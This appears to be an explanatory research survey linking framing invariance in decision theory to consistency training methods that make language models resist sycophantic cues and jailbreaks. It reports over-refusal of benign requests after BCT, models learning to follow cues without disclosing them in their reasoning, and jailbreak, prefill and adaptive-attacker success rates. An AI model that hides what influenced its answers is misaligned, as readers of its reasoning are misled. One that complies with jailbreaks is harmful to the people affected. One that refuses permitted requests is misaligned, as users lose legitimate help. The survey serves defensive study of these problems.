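# Framing invariance in language-model consistency training, and how far it carries over to coherent decisions

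## What do framing invariance and the expected-utility axioms require?

Consistency training teaches a language model to give the same response to prompts that differ only in something that should not matter, such as wording or a user's opinion. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, received a multiple-choice question about an oil spill and reasoned that spills typically reduce the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt also contained text favouring option B, the model reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on net, which supported B. It did not mention the added text. In the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 chose an incorrect option 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. When the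 model had answered correctly and the user only asked "Are you sure?", it changed its answer half of the time.

Text like this is a cue, meaning that it points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Chua and colleagues reduced the influence of cues by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. The usual terms for those examples come from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). A clean prompt is the original request. A wrapped prompt is the same request with a cue or a jailbreak added, where a jailbreak is text meant to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse. In one of the paper's pairs, the clean prompt asks for 2 + 2 and offers 5 as option A and 4 as option B, and the wrapped prompt opens with the user's remark "I like answer A, but what do you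 think?" Whatever the loss function, the model is trained to behave on the wrapped prompt as it does on the clean one, so the trainer needs no answer key. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) still uses such pairs, comparing four consistency methods on five models. It scores each method by how much more likely the model is to give the suggested answer when the prompt includes the suggestion.

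Decision theorists would describe the goal as a kind of description invariance, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same however the options are described. Expected utility theory is much broader and covers how an agent's choices among different options should fit together. A model can pass every test with clean and wrapped prompts without anyone having checked whether its choices fit together in this way.

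### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference ranks two options. The notation $q \succsim r$ means that the agent holds $q$ to be at least as good as $r$. If $r \succsim q$ also holds, the agent is indifferent ($q \sim r$); otherwise, the preference is strict ($q \succ r$). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, not the choices themselves. An experimenter's evidence about a language model's preferences is mostly its answers, so any claim about those preferences is an inference from the answers.

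A lottery over a fixed list of outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is a list of probabilities $q = (q_1, \dots, q_n)$, one for each outcome, that sum to 1. In a compound lottery, a prize may be a ticket to another lottery. In the survey *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, Starmer (2000) calls lotteries "prospects" and assumes that compound lotteries reduce to simple ones by the ordinary rules of probability. Under this assumption, a 25% chance of entering a game with an 80% chance of winning $45 is the same lottery as a 20% chance of winning $45.

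The utility $u(x)$ measures how much an outcome $x$ is worth to the agent, and the expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, $\sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738 because a gamble's expected payout is a poor predictor of what people will pay for it. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) note that a large majority of people prefer $800 for sure to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. A utility function that rises more slowly as money grows can explain this preference. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the sure $800 has utility 28.3 and the gamble has expected utility 26.9.

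### The four axioms and what follows from them

Bernoulli assumed that people have utilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead derived utilities from conditions on preferences. Demski's Alignment Forum entry on their theorem gives four conditions, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. In the list below, $(q, p;\, s, 1-p)$ is a lottery that yields $q$ with probability $p$ and $s$ otherwise.

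1. Completeness: for all $q$ and $r$, $q \succsim r$ or $r \succsim q$. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals. Violation: someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music, and for whom a slightly higher salary in law would not settle it (so the two were not simply tied).
2. Transitivity: if $q \succsim r$ and $r \succsim s$, then $q \succsim s$. Rankings do not run in circles. Violation: preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple.
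3. Continuity: if $q \succsim r \succsim s$, there is a probability $p$ such that $(q, p;\, s, 1-p) \sim r$. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Violation: preferring $2 to $1, but refusing to swap the $1 for a gamble on the $2 that carries any risk of death at all, however small.
4. Independence: if $q \succsim r$, then $(q, p;\, s, 1-p) \succsim (r, p;\, s, 1-p)$ for every $s$ and $p$. Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not reverse their order. Violation: taking a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45, but a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30.

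The independence example is the least obvious of these and the one people produce most readily. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) put the two choices to separate groups of students, some of whom would play for real money. Of 77 students, 78% preferred the sure $30. Of 81 others, 58% preferred the 20% chance of $45. If the utility of winning nothing is set at zero, preferring the sure $30 means that $u(30) > 0.8\,u(45)$. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives $0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(45)$, which means preferring the 25% chance of $30 to the 20% chance of $45. No $u$ therefore fits both majority preferences. Maurice Allais found the pattern in the 1950s, and Tversky and Kahneman call it the certainty effect because cutting a probability by a fixed factor has more impact when the outcome was initially certain.

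If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the representation theorem guarantees a utility function $u$ such that

$$q \succsim r \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i r_i\,u(x_i).$$

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. According to Starmer, completeness, transitivity and continuity are enough to guarantee that some function $V$ scores lotteries in order of preference. Independence then requires $V$ to be a probability-weighted sum, and it gives the theory most of its empirical content. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything, and it does not restrict what the agent wants, so a language model that cared only about the length of its replies could satisfy all four axioms.

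Many hold that a rational agent need not satisfy completeness, because rationality constrains the judgements an agent has without requiring a judgement about everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that it be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other requirements, transitivity in particular.

A common argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. If the person with circular tastes in fruit will pay a cent for each swap she prefers, she can start with a cherry and pay a cent to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. She then has what she started with, is three cents poorer, and would accept the same trades again.

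The money pump exposes a lack of coherence across decisions. Choices over different options are coherent if one utility function could account for all of them. Finding a failure of coherence takes at least two choices. Taking the sure $30 and taking the 20% chance of $45 are each compatible with expected utility, but the combination is not.

Kahneman and Tversky describe a more expensive combination of choices. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then choose an option in each. One decision offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The other offered a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Both majority choices were made by 73% of people, and together they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning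 $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so both the win and the loss are $10 better. No utility function that rises with money ranks the popular pair higher. When the researchers showed 86 people the combined options, all of them chose the better pair.

### Description invariance and procedure invariance

The standard demonstration that descriptions affect choices is a problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. An unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people, and there are two programmes to combat it. One group of students read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another group read descriptions of the same programmes in terms of deaths.

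| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, and the two gambles match in the same way. On the usual reading, both groups therefore faced the same decision, though some researchers dispute that the wordings are equivalent. The share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. Each wording is a frame, one of several descriptions of the same decision problem. Tversky and Kahneman use "decision frame" differently, to mean the decision-maker's own picture of the problem, which the wording only partly controls.

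The effect is hard to attribute to carelessness. It appeared among university faculty and physicians as well as students, and Kahneman and Tversky found it even when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. When shown their two answers, people were typically puzzled. After rereading, they still wanted the certain option in one wording and the gamble in the other, but also wanted to be consistent.

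Procedure invariance is the separate requirement that the ranking of two options should not depend on the method used to elicit it. The classic pair of methods is choosing between the options and pricing each one. For example, one bet might offer a large chance of a small prize, such as a 90% chance of $10, and the other a small chance of a large prize, such as a 10% chance of $90. Starmer reviews many experiments in which people tend to choose the likelier bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot. This can happen even when the bets are described identically in both tasks.

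Researchers disagree about what such preference reversals violate. If a person's price for each bet is what the bet is worth to her, her preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity. She prefers the likelier bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and a certain sum, prefers that sum to a smaller one, and is indifferent between the smaller sum and the likelier bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, attribute most of the effect instead to the pricing task, in which people overprice long shots. Starmer concludes that both intransitive preferences and the pricing task contribute. Anyone who asks a language model for choices and prices faces the same ambiguity, and has to decide whether the stated price was the model's valuation before counting a reversal as a broken axiom.

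### Why invariance is not on the list

None of the four axioms mentions descriptions, because the relation $\succsim$ holds between lotteries. People and language models, however, respond to descriptions of lotteries. Let $L(d)$ be the lottery that a description $d$ refers to. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" have the same $L(d)$. The theory therefore contains only one certain option and one gamble, and it can't represent an agent who takes the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other. Description invariance is the assumption that choices between descriptions depend only on the lotteries described. Without it, there is no single relation $\succsim$ for the axioms to be true or false of. Starmer remarks that the assumption seems so natural to economists that they rarely discuss it when stating a theory.

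One could still test the axioms within each frame by holding the wording fixed. An agent could satisfy all four axioms in both frames yet violate invariance, if it had a risk-averse utility function when it reads about lives saved and a risk-seeking one when it reads about deaths.

The $30 and $45 gambles show both kinds of failure. Tversky and Kahneman gave another 85 students a two-stage version. The game had a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where the options were a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. The students had to choose before the game began. By the reduction rule, this is the same as choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. But 74% picked the $30, compared with 42% in the one-stage version. People probably ignore the first stage, since it is the same for both options, and then treat the $30 as certain. Tversky and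 Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect. They distinguish it from the certainty effect, which conflicts with the axioms, and write that pseudocertainty violates the "more fundamental" requirement that preferences not depend on how a problem is described.

These figures compare different groups, but in a medical version, individuals reversed their own choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, asked 72 physicians to choose between a safer treatment with a shorter life expectancy and a riskier one with a longer life expectancy, in three cases built like the three money problems. Of those who chose the safer treatment when it was certain to work, 64% switched to the riskier one when both chances of survival were a quarter as high. Of those who chose the riskier treatment in that second case, 56% went back to the safer one when the same probabilities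 came in two stages.

In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman do include invariance among the assumptions of expected utility. They name four substantive assumptions, ordered from the easiest to reject as a standard of rational choice to the hardest: cancellation, transitivity, dominance and invariance. They treat completeness (which they call comparability) and continuity as technical assumptions.

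| Assumption | Relation to the four axioms | Argument for it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation: ignore any state of the world in which the options give the same result | Corresponds to independence | Only one state will actually occur, so it makes sense to compare the options state by state | Many theorists reject it |
| Transitivity | The same axiom | Circular preferences allow a money pump | Open to question, for instance if regret makes an option's value depend on the alternative |
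| Dominance: choose an option that is better in one state and at least as good in all others | Follows from the four, if utility rises with the prize | Perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice | Seems essential |
| Invariance | The axioms presuppose it | Changes of form that leave the outcomes alone should leave the choice alone | All theorists accept it |

The ordering matches how theorists had responded to results, such as Allais's, that conflict with expected-utility theory. Many built theories that drop cancellation and keep the rest, and a few dropped transitivity but kept dominance and invariance. Invariance remained a standard for rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory allows choices to vary with the frame, but they offer it only as a description of behaviour. They conclude that no single theory can serve as both a description of how people choose and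 a standard for how they should.

The ordering ranks the assumptions by their appeal, and satisfying invariance does not guarantee satisfying the less appealing ones. In practice, though, failures of invariance and of the other assumptions do overlap. In one of the 1986 experiments, all 88 participants picked the dominant of two lotteries when the researchers listed every colour of marble separately, which made the dominance visible. When the researchers merged colours that paid the same amount, the dominance was hidden, and 58% of another 124 people picked the inferior lottery.

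Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to value options by a plain average, such as the expected number of survivors, which is the same however the problem is worded. They consider this clearly inadequate for decisions about money and useless for outcomes without a natural unit. The other is to convert every version of a problem into the same standard form before evaluating it, as business students learn to do by restating their decisions in terms of total assets.

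Consistency training is closer to the canonical approach, with the clean prompt as the standard form. But the clean prompt is also framed. If it describes the disease programmes by lives saved, a model trained to match its clean answers on other versions of the prompt will repeat the choice it makes under that wording. Invariance gives no reason to prefer that choice to the one the model would make after reading about deaths. A wrapped prompt, unlike the second wording of the disease problem, adds text to the request and leaves the options unchanged. It describes the same problem only if the added text provides no evidence, and a user's opinion sometimes does.

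## How are models trained to ignore biasing cues and jailbreak text?

Consistency-training methods differ in what they compare between the clean and wrapped prompts. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) compares written responses. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares activations, the numbers a model computes to produce a response. Several methods from 2026 compare something narrower, such as how often the model picks a particular answer.

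### Training on the model's own clean responses

Chua and colleagues carry out BCT in three steps.

1. Sample a response. The model receives the clean question with an instruction to think step by step, and the researchers save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue. They insert text into the question that suggests one of the options. A random draw decides which option, so the suggestion is sometimes right.
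3. Fine-tune. The model trains on the wrapped prompt, with the saved response as the target.

In the oil-spill example, the model would see the prompt that favours option B, followed by its own earlier reasoning for option A. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid p)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the response $y$ after the prompt $p$. For a saved response $y$, the loss is

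$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}).$$

This is the usual fine-tuning loss, applied to an unusual pairing of prompt and response. The random draw matters because a model trained only on wrong suggestions could reduce the loss by avoiding whatever the user suggests. When the draw is random, the suggestion doesn't help predict which answer the researchers saved, so the loss discourages following correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

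Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 of these pairs, half with reasoning and half with only an answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 versions of the suggestion so that GPT-3.5 would not just learn to ignore one phrase. The researchers also added 10,000 ordinary instructions, paired with GPT-3.5's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning a model on this much of its own output might change its behaviour even if no prompt contained a cue. To check, the researchers trained a self-training control on the same amount of text, pairing clean prompts with the clean responses. They compared the models by their biased reasoning rate,

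$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{model picks } b \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}) - P(\text{model picks } b \mid p_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $b$ is an incorrect option that the cue favours. Subtracting the clean rate removes the cases in which the model would have picked $b$ anyway.

For user suggestions, the rate was 23% before training, 16% for the control and 3% after BCT, on question sets that the training data did not include. About a third of the 20-point reduction therefore appeared without any cues in training. The pairing accounts for the other 13 points. (Cues that were absent from training lost less of their influence on average.)

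Some of the biased reasoning would be hard for a human grader to catch. Chua and colleagues read 971 explanations on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, and judged whether each biased one was coherent and supported its conclusion. The share of explanations that were biased but coherent fell from 27.2% for GPT-3.5 to 15.1% after BCT. A grader who could not check the premises might reward such an explanation, but BCT does not require anyone to notice the error.

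The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control scored 61.1%, so the cues probably did not cause the drop. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on adversarial tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake. One would expect such a drop if training taught the model to ignore some text it should have followed.

BCT also needs a version of the prompt without the cue. A user's opinion is easy to delete, but Chua and colleagues point out that multiple-choice options always come in some order. If a model favours whichever option comes first, there is no neutral version of the question to take training responses from.

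### Matching activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A cue can change the answer only by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether restoring the clean activations would remove a cue's effect. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on a clean question and recorded its residual stream at every layer and token. They then ran it on the wrapped version, replacing its activations with the recorded ones until it began to respond. With this intervention, called activation patching, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. Patching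 only layer 20 gave 65%, which suggested that training should cover all the layers.

Patching requires a clean copy of the prompt, which a deployed model does not have. ACT instead trains the model to compute the clean activations from the wrapped prompt. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ be the residual stream at token $t$ and layer $l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\!\left(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right)\right\|^2\right].$$

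Here $\theta_{\text{init}}$ stands for the parameters before training, and $\mathbb{E}_{t,l}$ is an average over tokens and layers. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, holds the clean activations fixed, so training only moves the wrapped activations towards the clean ones. The double bars denote distance. If the residual stream had only two numbers, (1, 3) on the clean prompt and (2, 1) on the wrapped one, the squared distance would be $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$.

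The average covers only the matching suffix, the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. When a user's remark comes before a question about 2 + 2, the matching suffix is the question, because the remark's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt. The question's activations differ between the prompts mainly because, in one of them, the model has already processed the remark. Irpan and colleagues tried matching activations at all positions, but the model's behaviour diverged. Restricting the loss to the suffix made training more stable. But if a jailbreak adds text after the request, the suffix may contain only a few formatting tokens. ACT was less effective against such jailbreaks, though it still reduced their success.

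On Gemma 2 2B, ACT raised the rate of avoiding wrong suggestions from 49% to 64%, less than half the gain from patching. BCT raised it to 62%. The two methods also scored similarly on three larger Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable Google model from 2025, already avoided 86.0% of wrong suggestions. ACT left that almost unchanged at 86.7%, and BCT raised it to 89.2%.

Irpan and colleagues recommend training a model on its own responses because developers often reuse responses from people or older models, which can be worse than what the current model would produce. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's clean responses, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own responses, it scored 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiments, where the older responses came from a more recent predecessor, using the current model's own responses showed no consistent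 advantage.

### Jailbreaks and refused benign requests

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests from a public test set in role-play or other text, then added a filter that kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Without the filter, the training data could include pairs in which the model had complied with the clean request, which would teach it to comply with the wrapped one as well.

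Irpan and colleagues explicitly assume that the model already behaves well on clean prompts, because training can otherwise make it consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) showed in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that consistency training can reinforce misalignment a model already has.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and on two sets of benign requests that look harmful. The untrained model's averages below are simple means of its scores on the two sets.

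| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildguardTest attacks that succeeded | Average attack success | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 75.5% |

BCT blocked almost all the attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the benign requests, up from about 6%. ACT increased refusals much less but let through more than a third of the attacks. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT did not increase refusals, but ClearHarm attacks still succeeded 56.3% of the time, down from 76.4%.

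The refusal figures probably overstate what ordinary users would notice, since the benign requests were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The figures are also imprecise, because there were only 191 requests. Developers usually include similar requests, with helpful answers, in safety training. Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding them would reduce the refusals. Some of their other BCT runs refused fewer benign requests but gave weaker protection. The table reports the run that best balanced the two on separate validation data.

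### Whether BCT and ACT make the same change

Irpan and colleagues tracked the ACT loss, which measures the mismatch in activations between clean and wrapped prompts, and the BCT loss, which measures the mismatch in responses, while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's view. ACT barely reduced the BCT loss, and BCT moved the clean and wrapped activations further apart. Both methods made the model less sycophantic, so it seems a model can stop following a suggestion without processing the two prompts in the same way.

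Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused jailbreaks differently after each method. After BCT, it tended to decline directly. After ACT, it more often explained its refusal at length or stayed in its assigned role while withholding the harmful information. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT makes responses less varied because it trains on specific words.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* adds two methods that match other internal quantities. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer has an attention part that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately.

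- Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches where the model attends. For each token, an attention head distributes weights that sum to 1 over that token and the earlier ones. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clean and wrapped weights, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. It penalises a model for shifting its attention from the question to the user's opinion.
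- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the intermediate values inside the MLP. The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the clean and wrapped values, so it ignores their overall size. The researchers freeze the MLP itself and train only the attention weights, which means that the model has to change what information reaches the MLP.

Averaged over five models, AttCT reduced biased reasoning to 1.9% of its original rate on one held-out sycophancy test, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT. On a second test, which used suggested answers on MMLU, ACT did best, reducing biased reasoning to 3% of its original rate. None of the internal methods is clearly best, because the ranking depends on the test.

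The paper's analysis of Gemma 3 4B suggests that BCT works differently from the other methods. The researchers measured how each method changed the model's activations, on average, over the same 300 prompts. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT shifted the activations in similar directions, and training on any one of their losses reduced the other two. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs at the attention and MLP outputs, and partly opposed to theirs in deeper layers. Blocking the shift at a single middle layer removed nearly all of BCT's effect, as it did for the other methods, so BCT had not simply adjusted the model's final output.

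The choice of target matters more when the prompt is not a request with text around it. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. BCT eliminated the extra compliance from these attacks. The three internal methods were unusable because their losses gave almost no training signal. The attack comes after the prompt, so it leaves the activations on the prompt unchanged. In another test, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers until it wrote as if distressed. BCT nearly eliminated these responses, while the internal methods made them more common.

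### Reasoning models and adaptive attackers

BCT is harder to apply to models that write long chains of thought before answering, because it has to train on hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens per example. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied ACT to about six tokens instead. Their jailbreaks rewrite the harmful request entirely, so the only text the clean and wrapped prompts share at the end is the formatting that marks the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reasoning. ACT matches the activations on those formatting tokens, before the model has written anything.

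The researchers tested five reasoning models against adaptive attackers. For each defended model, they trained a separate attacker to write new jailbreaks, using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded and the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Success, no defence | Success, BCT | Success, ACT | MMLU change, BCT | MMLU change, ACT |
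|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | −2.4 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | −1.0 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88% | 57% | 33% | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | −2.4 | −5.8 |

ACT did at least as well as BCT on every model, which reverses the result on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also lowered general accuracy more than BCT did on every model. Reasoning may explain part of the reversal, since Irpan and colleagues had turned Gemini's reasoning off. The amount of data may also matter. Shah and colleagues trained on about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, roughly a tenth of what Irpan and colleagues used, and BCT appears to need many examples.

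Another experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Shah and colleagues took jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model and saved the reasoning that had led it to comply. They inserted this reasoning into the defended models and let them write only the final response. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, but most models trained with BCT followed the inserted reasoning. BCT had apparently taught the models to reach a refusal through their reasoning, so replacing that reasoning usually removed the refusal.

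Shah and colleagues also found that, in Qwen3-8B, the change ACT made at those six tokens was close to a single direction in activation space. Adding a large multiple of this direction to the untrained model made it refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting the same amount from the trained model made it comply with nearly all of them. With that much added, the untrained model also refused 21% of benign requests. The effect was only partial in three of the other four models. At least in Qwen3-8B, training for invariance to rewording seems to have worked largely by making the model more likely to refuse. This is a useful defence, but a model could learn it without learning to treat reworded requests alike in general.

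### Matching rates instead of responses

BCT trains a model to copy its response to a clean prompt, which never mentions the biasing cue because the prompt didn't contain one. It therefore penalises a model for mentioning the user's suggestion, even if the model then answers correctly. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, worry that models will learn to follow a cue without mentioning it. People who read a model's reasoning would then learn less about what influenced it.

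Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. Let $p_c$ and $p_w$ be the shares of clean and wrapped responses that give the suggested answer. For a wrapped response, let $T = 1$ if it gives that answer and $T = 0$ otherwise. Reinforcement learning then gives each wrapped response the reward

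$$r = -(p_w - p_c)(T - p_w).$$

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer on 40% of wrapped prompts and 5% of clean ones. A response that gives the suggested answer receives a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and any other response receives $-0.35 \times (-0.4) = 0.14$. Once the rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't matter whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

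Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, open-weight models from Meta and OpenAI, on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option. BCT and RMCT both made the models switch to that option less often, and BCT had the larger effect. When the cue still changed the answer, BCT made both models much less likely to mention it. A control trained on clean prompts alone showed no such drop, so the pairing in BCT caused it. RMCT caused no significant drop in Llama, but it did in GPT-OSS-20B on the trained cue. Rewarding only the answer therefore reduces the pressure to conceal a cue but does not eliminate it.

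RMCT worked with 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. RMCT does not save computing, however, because it uses 256 responses per question, or 16,384 in total.

RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, using the average rate across all versions of a question as the target. This would suit the disease problem, where neither wording is neutral. If a model chose the certain option 72% of the time when reading about lives saved and 22% when reading about deaths, training would pull both rates towards 47%. The wording would then not affect how often the model chose the certain option, although its answer could still vary each time. Imran and colleagues describe this approach but used a clean reference in all their experiments.

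### Training on the model's current responses

BCT saves its target responses before training starts, so the model practises continuing text that began well but not recovering once its own response has begun to follow a cue. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) has the model respond to the wrapped prompt throughout training and corrects those responses. This makes the training data "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the current version of the model.

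A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. The model being trained, the student, receives the wrapped prompt and writes a response $y$. The teacher receives the clean prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of $y$. For token $y_t$, the training signal is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, p_{\text{clean}}),$$

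where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, $\delta_t$ is $\log 6$, or about 1.8, and training makes the token less likely. Averaged over the student's responses, $\delta_t$ is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when student and teacher assign the same probabilities.

Across three models, the student picked the wrong answer suggested by a user 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. These rates include cases in which the model would have made the same mistake without the suggestion. The on-policy method also blocked about 99% of jailbreak attempts from an adaptive attacker. Its advantage over BCT is unclear, because the paper reports 87% for BCT in the abstract but implies about 95% in the results section.

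Han and colleagues report far worse side effects from BCT than earlier papers. After jailbreak training, GPT-OSS-20B scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the on-policy version preserved much more of the model's ability. Shah and colleagues had trained the same model against jailbreaks with BCT, and it lost only 2.4 points on MMLU. Their training included a loss term on benign prompts to protect general ability. In their work on malicious instructions hidden in documents, however, BCT cut Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%, and settings that avoided this gave weaker protection. The damage seems to depend heavily on the training settings. The two papers share authors, who used BCT as the baseline for methods they were proposing, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

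On-policy training, like BCT, requires that some version of the prompt already gets the right behaviour from the teacher. Han and colleagues also use it to add behaviour that the model normally lacks. In one experiment, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the student's prompt contained only a parent's request for a snack recipe. The student learned to raise the hazard unprompted. The loss was the same one that removed the influence of a user's opinion. The prompt pairs that people choose therefore determine whether a model learns to ignore a piece of text or to act as though the text were there.

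## How are models trained to answer paraphrases alike?

One question in COPA, a benchmark about cause and effect, asks what blocked someone's view of a movie screen. The options are a couple whispering behind them and a tall person sitting in front. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) lists several wordings of this question. One is "Select the most plausible cause", and in another the user hesitates between the two options and asks for help. A model should give the same answer to all of them. BCT and ACT take their target from the clean prompt, but none of these wordings is the clean one, so a method for paraphrases needs another way to choose the answer that the other wordings should match.

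Earlier work on consistency did have a privileged version. Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, trained classifiers to make similar predictions for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it. For text, they made the copy by back-translation, which means translating a passage into another language and back again. According to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), such copies are realistic enough that it is safe to demand the same prediction for both. *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation* (2020) applies the idea to summaries, with the loss

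$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ is the usual loss on labelled examples, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions for the original and the copy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Training changes only the prediction for the copy, so the prediction for the original is a fixed target, much like the response to the clean prompt in BCT.

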